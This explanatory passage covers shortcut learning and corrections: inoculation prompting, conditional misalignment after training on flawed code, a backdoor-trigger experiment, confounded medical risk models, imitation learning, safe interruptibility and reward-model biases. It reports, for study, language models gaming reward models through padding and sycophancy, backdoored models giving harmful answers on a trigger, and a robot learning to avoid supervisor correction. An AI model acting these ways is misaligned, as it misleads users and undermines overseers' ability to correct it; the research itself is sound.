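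If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should also protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found that how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour correlated with how well it protected against it, at 0.90 for the ambiance shortcut and 0.57 to 0.69 in three other tests. To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Training with the prompt "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish almost as well as asking for Spanish directly. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

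### When the prompt becomes a trigger

A model could also stop showing a behaviour because it has tied everything it learned to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalization. Even text unrelated to the behaviour might have this effect if it appears in every training example. The model would then lose wanted behaviours as well as unwanted ones when that text is missing.

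The analysis tests this in seven set-ups from the two original papers. In several, irrelevant training prompts, such as a remark about honey or the planet Venus, also weakened what the model had learned. Irrelevant prompts did not have this effect in the Spanish and capitals experiment, but the fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both habits instead of only the one it named. When the researchers replaced that prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no fixed text could act as a trigger, the wanted habit returned and so did some of the unwanted one. In another set-up, rewording restored most of the wanted habit and increased the unwanted one only slightly.

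Conditionalization therefore explains part of the effect, though the analysis could not show how much. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts were much less effective than relevant ones. The new tests also used smaller models and only one training run for each result. Still, anyone who tests inoculation should include an irrelevant prompt for comparison and check that the model still shows the wanted behaviour.

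The unwanted behaviour can also come back when a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Inoculated models passed the usual tests but still gave some harmful answers when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning. This happened less often, but did not stop, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. Models further trained on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation could also still give harmful answers when a prompt contained cues from the code used in the earlier training.

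### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of these corrections require someone to know what the shortcut is. Group DRO and last-layer retraining need group labels, and inoculation requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. The description used for inoculation can be vague, though. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data that taught it to give harmful answers whenever a secret marker appeared. When the training prompt told the model it was malicious only if "an unusual token" was present, the marker became much less effective. Telling the model it was malicious without mentioning a trigger had a much smaller effect.

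When a shortcut is strong, a network's mistakes can reveal the exceptions to it. Training twice first trains a network that relies heavily on the shortcut, then trains a second one that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without labels marking the exceptions among the training images, although the method's developers used labeled exceptions in a separate set to choose the settings. Mulchandani and Kim found that mistakes did not pick out the exceptions when the shortcut was as weak as glasses were. Removing the hardest examples works in that case, but is likely to discard the exceptions when the shortcut is strong. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut may not know which method to choose.

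Programs that search for shortcuts can help, but not reliably. Delzer and Bender used one that groups images by which parts influenced the network. For the smile images, only 20% of those it placed in one group of exceptions belonged there. In other data, it missed the intended shortcut and grouped images by a black bar or by background colour, which may have been unplanned shortcuts. A developer looking for unknown problems would want to know about these, but the researchers had no labels to check them with.

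CFKD is the most promising of these methods for an unknown shortcut in images, because the teacher only has to judge whether an altered picture still shows, say, a smile. But its good results came from using a network as the teacher, and a person would have to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for a data set of 1,000. The person would also need to recognize the core feature, which is harder in a picture of a tissue sample than in a picture of a smile.

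## When does correction itself create misleading associations?

Suppose the forager's companion secretly removes every poisonous mushroom from her basket before she cooks. She never falls ill, so she has reason to think brown caps are always safe. His help protects her while it lasts, but it also hides the exceptions she could have learned about spores from. He made no mistakes, and she would be misled only because she doesn't know what he did. Correctors can also leave traces that a learner mistakes for reasons, and they can pass on their own biases.

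### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Given one patient who died and one who survived, they ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression. Another program was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

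The researchers asked doctors about this rule, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

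The models had learned the risk under existing care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without the extra care. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

| Patients | Risk of death without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who receive it | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

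If a share q of patients receive intensive care, the recorded risk is q times the risk with that care plus (1 − q) times the risk without it. For patients with asthma, this is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. If a hospital treated them all at home because of this low figure, q would fall to zero and deaths would rise from 65 to 200 per 1,000. Neither more records from the same hospitals nor a test on held-back patients would reveal the problem, because the same share of those patients with asthma received intensive care.

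The 6.5% is still the right figure for some uses. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that such a model suits a health insurer but needs to be repaired before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, because they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

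Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on 14,199 of the patients, using a model that adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and people could still read it. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

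Caruana et al. suggest deleting the asthma score or redrawing it by hand. Deleting it treats asthma as having no effect on risk, which is still wrong if asthma raises the risk. The correct score has to come from medical knowledge because, as they point out, collecting the data needed to estimate it would be unethical.

### The brake light

A learner that copies an expert can mistake an effect of the expert's decisions for a reason behind them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The video shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. A program that learns from the same video with the dashboard covered drives well, because it has to rely on seeing the pedestrians to decide when to brake.

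The wrong rule can look good on recorded data. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames includes ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light follows the brake pedal with a delay of one frame. "Brake when the light is on" then repeats what the driver did one frame earlier. It is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. But when the program drives by itself, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so it never begins to brake.

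De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the program's input. In the three video games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Programs without this information approached the expert's performance as they received more demonstrations, while programs with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the programs with the added information were better at predicting the expert's moves in held-back recordings but worse at playing.

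The extra information did harm because the expert's actions determined the number on the screen in the recordings, while the program's own actions determined it during play.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act with any subset of its input features hidden. They then looked for the right subset in two ways:

- They let the network act with different features hidden and recorded the total reward each time.
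- They found situations where hiding different features led to the most disagreement, and asked the expert what to do in them. For the driving program, a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off would be such a situation.

Both methods identified the true causes in the two simplest tasks. The trial runs took tens of attempts. The question method needed far fewer questions than a standard method of consulting the expert, which took hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the video games, only the trial runs worked. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. Trial runs are harder to justify outside a simulation, because a real car testing the brake-light rule could hit someone.

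*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both questions and trial runs by varying the conditions at the start of each demonstration. If the designers change where a pedestrian stands, the image of the pedestrian changes and so does the driver's later braking. The brake light at the first moment doesn't change, because nobody has braked yet. The method hides any observation that isn't linked to the expert's actions in this way. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that it never hides anything the expert uses, under certain assumptions, including that the expert isn't fooled by irrelevant information. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

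### Interruptions

Programs that learn from rewards can pick up a similar bias when a person sometimes overrides their actions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Suppose a robot can earn 6 points by sorting boxes indoors or 10 by going outside to carry a box in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a supervisor makes the robot come back inside without earning any points.

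After each action, the robot adjusts the action's estimated value Q towards the reward r plus the value of what comes next. Two common rules calculate the second part differently:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, so its target is r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a).
- Sarsa uses the action a′ that the robot actually takes there, so its target is r + γ Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the new situation and γ, which we can set to 1, is a discount on later rewards. With Q-learning, going outside is worth 10, because carrying a box is the best action there. With Sarsa, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5, because the average includes the times when the supervisor sent the robot back. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to stay indoors.

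Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions of this kind don't bias what Q-learning eventually learns, as long as the robot still tries every action often enough. The interruptions can bias Sarsa, but a small change prevents this. The modified rule uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself, even when the supervisor made it do something else.

Each value is correct under different conditions, like the two risks for patients with asthma. Going outside earns 5 points on average while the supervisor keeps intervening, and 10 if nobody interferes. A designer usually wants the robot to learn from the 10, since otherwise it learns to avoid being corrected. Q-learning's protection covers only interruptions that replace the robot's choice of action. If the supervisor also took away points, a robot using Q-learning would learn to avoid the penalty.

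### Reward models

Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe the usual procedure, in which a separate program, the reward model, scores each response. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a 2-point lead gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

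Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time. The reward model fits their choices best by giving the longer one an extra point, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73. The language model can then earn that point by padding its answers. If annotators tend to choose responses that agree with the user, the language model can learn sycophancy the same way.

Ye and colleagues try to reduce a reward model's reliance on several of these shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, measures suspected shortcuts in each response, for example by counting characters and having another language model rate flattery from 0 to 10. It then penalizes the reward model if the model's scores correlate with these measurements. A standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero.

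The gain in accuracy was small. On one test of reward models, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the next best method. On another, RM-Bench, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. In RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, where the better response has the plainer style, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Another model scored 53.0%. A correlation of zero between score and length may not be the right target, because if good responses are longer on average, a perfect judge's scores would also correlate with length.

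### Training on ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, change the training data instead. They add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, and randomly label one response in each pair as the winner.

Training on ties labelled by coin flip can remove a model's preference for longer responses. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tie 2 points higher, which implies an 88% chance of winning. If the coin flip picks the longer response, the error is 0.12 and training raises the lead slightly. If it picks the shorter one, the error is 0.88 and training lowers the lead much more. On average the lead shrinks until it reaches zero, where the two changes are equal in size. The model's use of quality is unaffected because the tied responses don't differ in quality.

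Moya and colleagues analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their theorems assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and that training changes the scores only moderately. They first prove that a model will generally give weight to a spurious feature, such as length, if preferred responses have more of it on average or if it correlates with quality, although these two effects can cancel. More data from the same source doesn't remove this weight. But unlimited data would give length no weight if annotators' choices depended on quality alone, in exactly the way the formula assumes, and the model could measure quality perfectly.

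They then prove that, under a further technical condition, adding ties never increases a suitably scaled measure of reliance on spurious features. It reduces that reliance if the ties differ in features that the model is using. In a simple case where all the spurious features vary equally, the fraction of the original weight that remains is at most

(1 − t) / (1 − t + tk),

where t is the share of ties in the data and k is how much the spurious features vary in ties compared with ordinary pairs, measured by variance.

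| Share of ties | Weight remaining if k = 1 | Weight remaining if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

With 10% ties, the weight on spurious features can fall by a tenth or by more than a third, depending on how strongly the tied responses contrast. Experiments with linear models matched the formula when k was 5.

Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but ties helped them too. When Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlations, a small network trained on ordinary pairs was right about 25% of the time, and more data did not help. With 25% ties, it was right about 70% of the time. They also trained a small Llama language model to choose between hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with quality. Adding ties raised its accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed,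 and left it at 92% when the correlation stayed the same.

A model that already rates two responses equally learns nothing from a tie between them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore chose the ties on which a model trained without ties had the strongest preferences. In a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces random labels with labels that always go against the favoured style, weighted so that the average difference in style across all the training pairs is zero. This requires knowing which style is favoured, whereas random labels can work on features that nobody has identified.

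The main difficulty is finding real ties. The hotel data were all artificial, so the researchers knew each hotel's quality. With real responses, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and that judgement can have the same bias as the original preferences. If an annotator thinks a padded answer is as good as a better short one, training on the pair teaches the model to overlook the difference in quality. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reply concedes that ties can't take a model beyond the most careful judgement available. They can still reduce its reliance on things that only impress a hasty judge.

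### Who intervened, when and why

A hospital that records who received intensive care can compare patients with and without asthma among those who did not receive it. In the invented example, this gives the correct risks of 20% with asthma and 10% without. But if doctors withheld intensive care only from the mildest asthma cases, these patients would still look safe. So the hospital also has to record why doctors made each decision, including how ill the patient seemed. If every patient with asthma received intensive care, the hospital could not make this comparison, whatever it recorded.

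For a program that copies a driver, the most important thing to record is the time of each action. The designer can then see that the brake light always comes on after the driver brakes, and hide the light from the program. For a robot, the designer should mark which actions the supervisor imposed and also record the action the robot would have chosen, because the modified version of Sarsa needs it.

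Developers who collect preferences should record who judged each pair of responses, what the annotator saw and why they chose one over the other. If an annotator often writes "more thorough", developers can check whether the chosen responses contain more information or only more words. They should also let annotators mark a pair as equal, and keep those pairs for training.

The forager's companion could leave her a note saying that, before she cooked, he removed two brown-capped mushrooms because their spores were purple. She would then have two exceptions to learn from without having eaten either.
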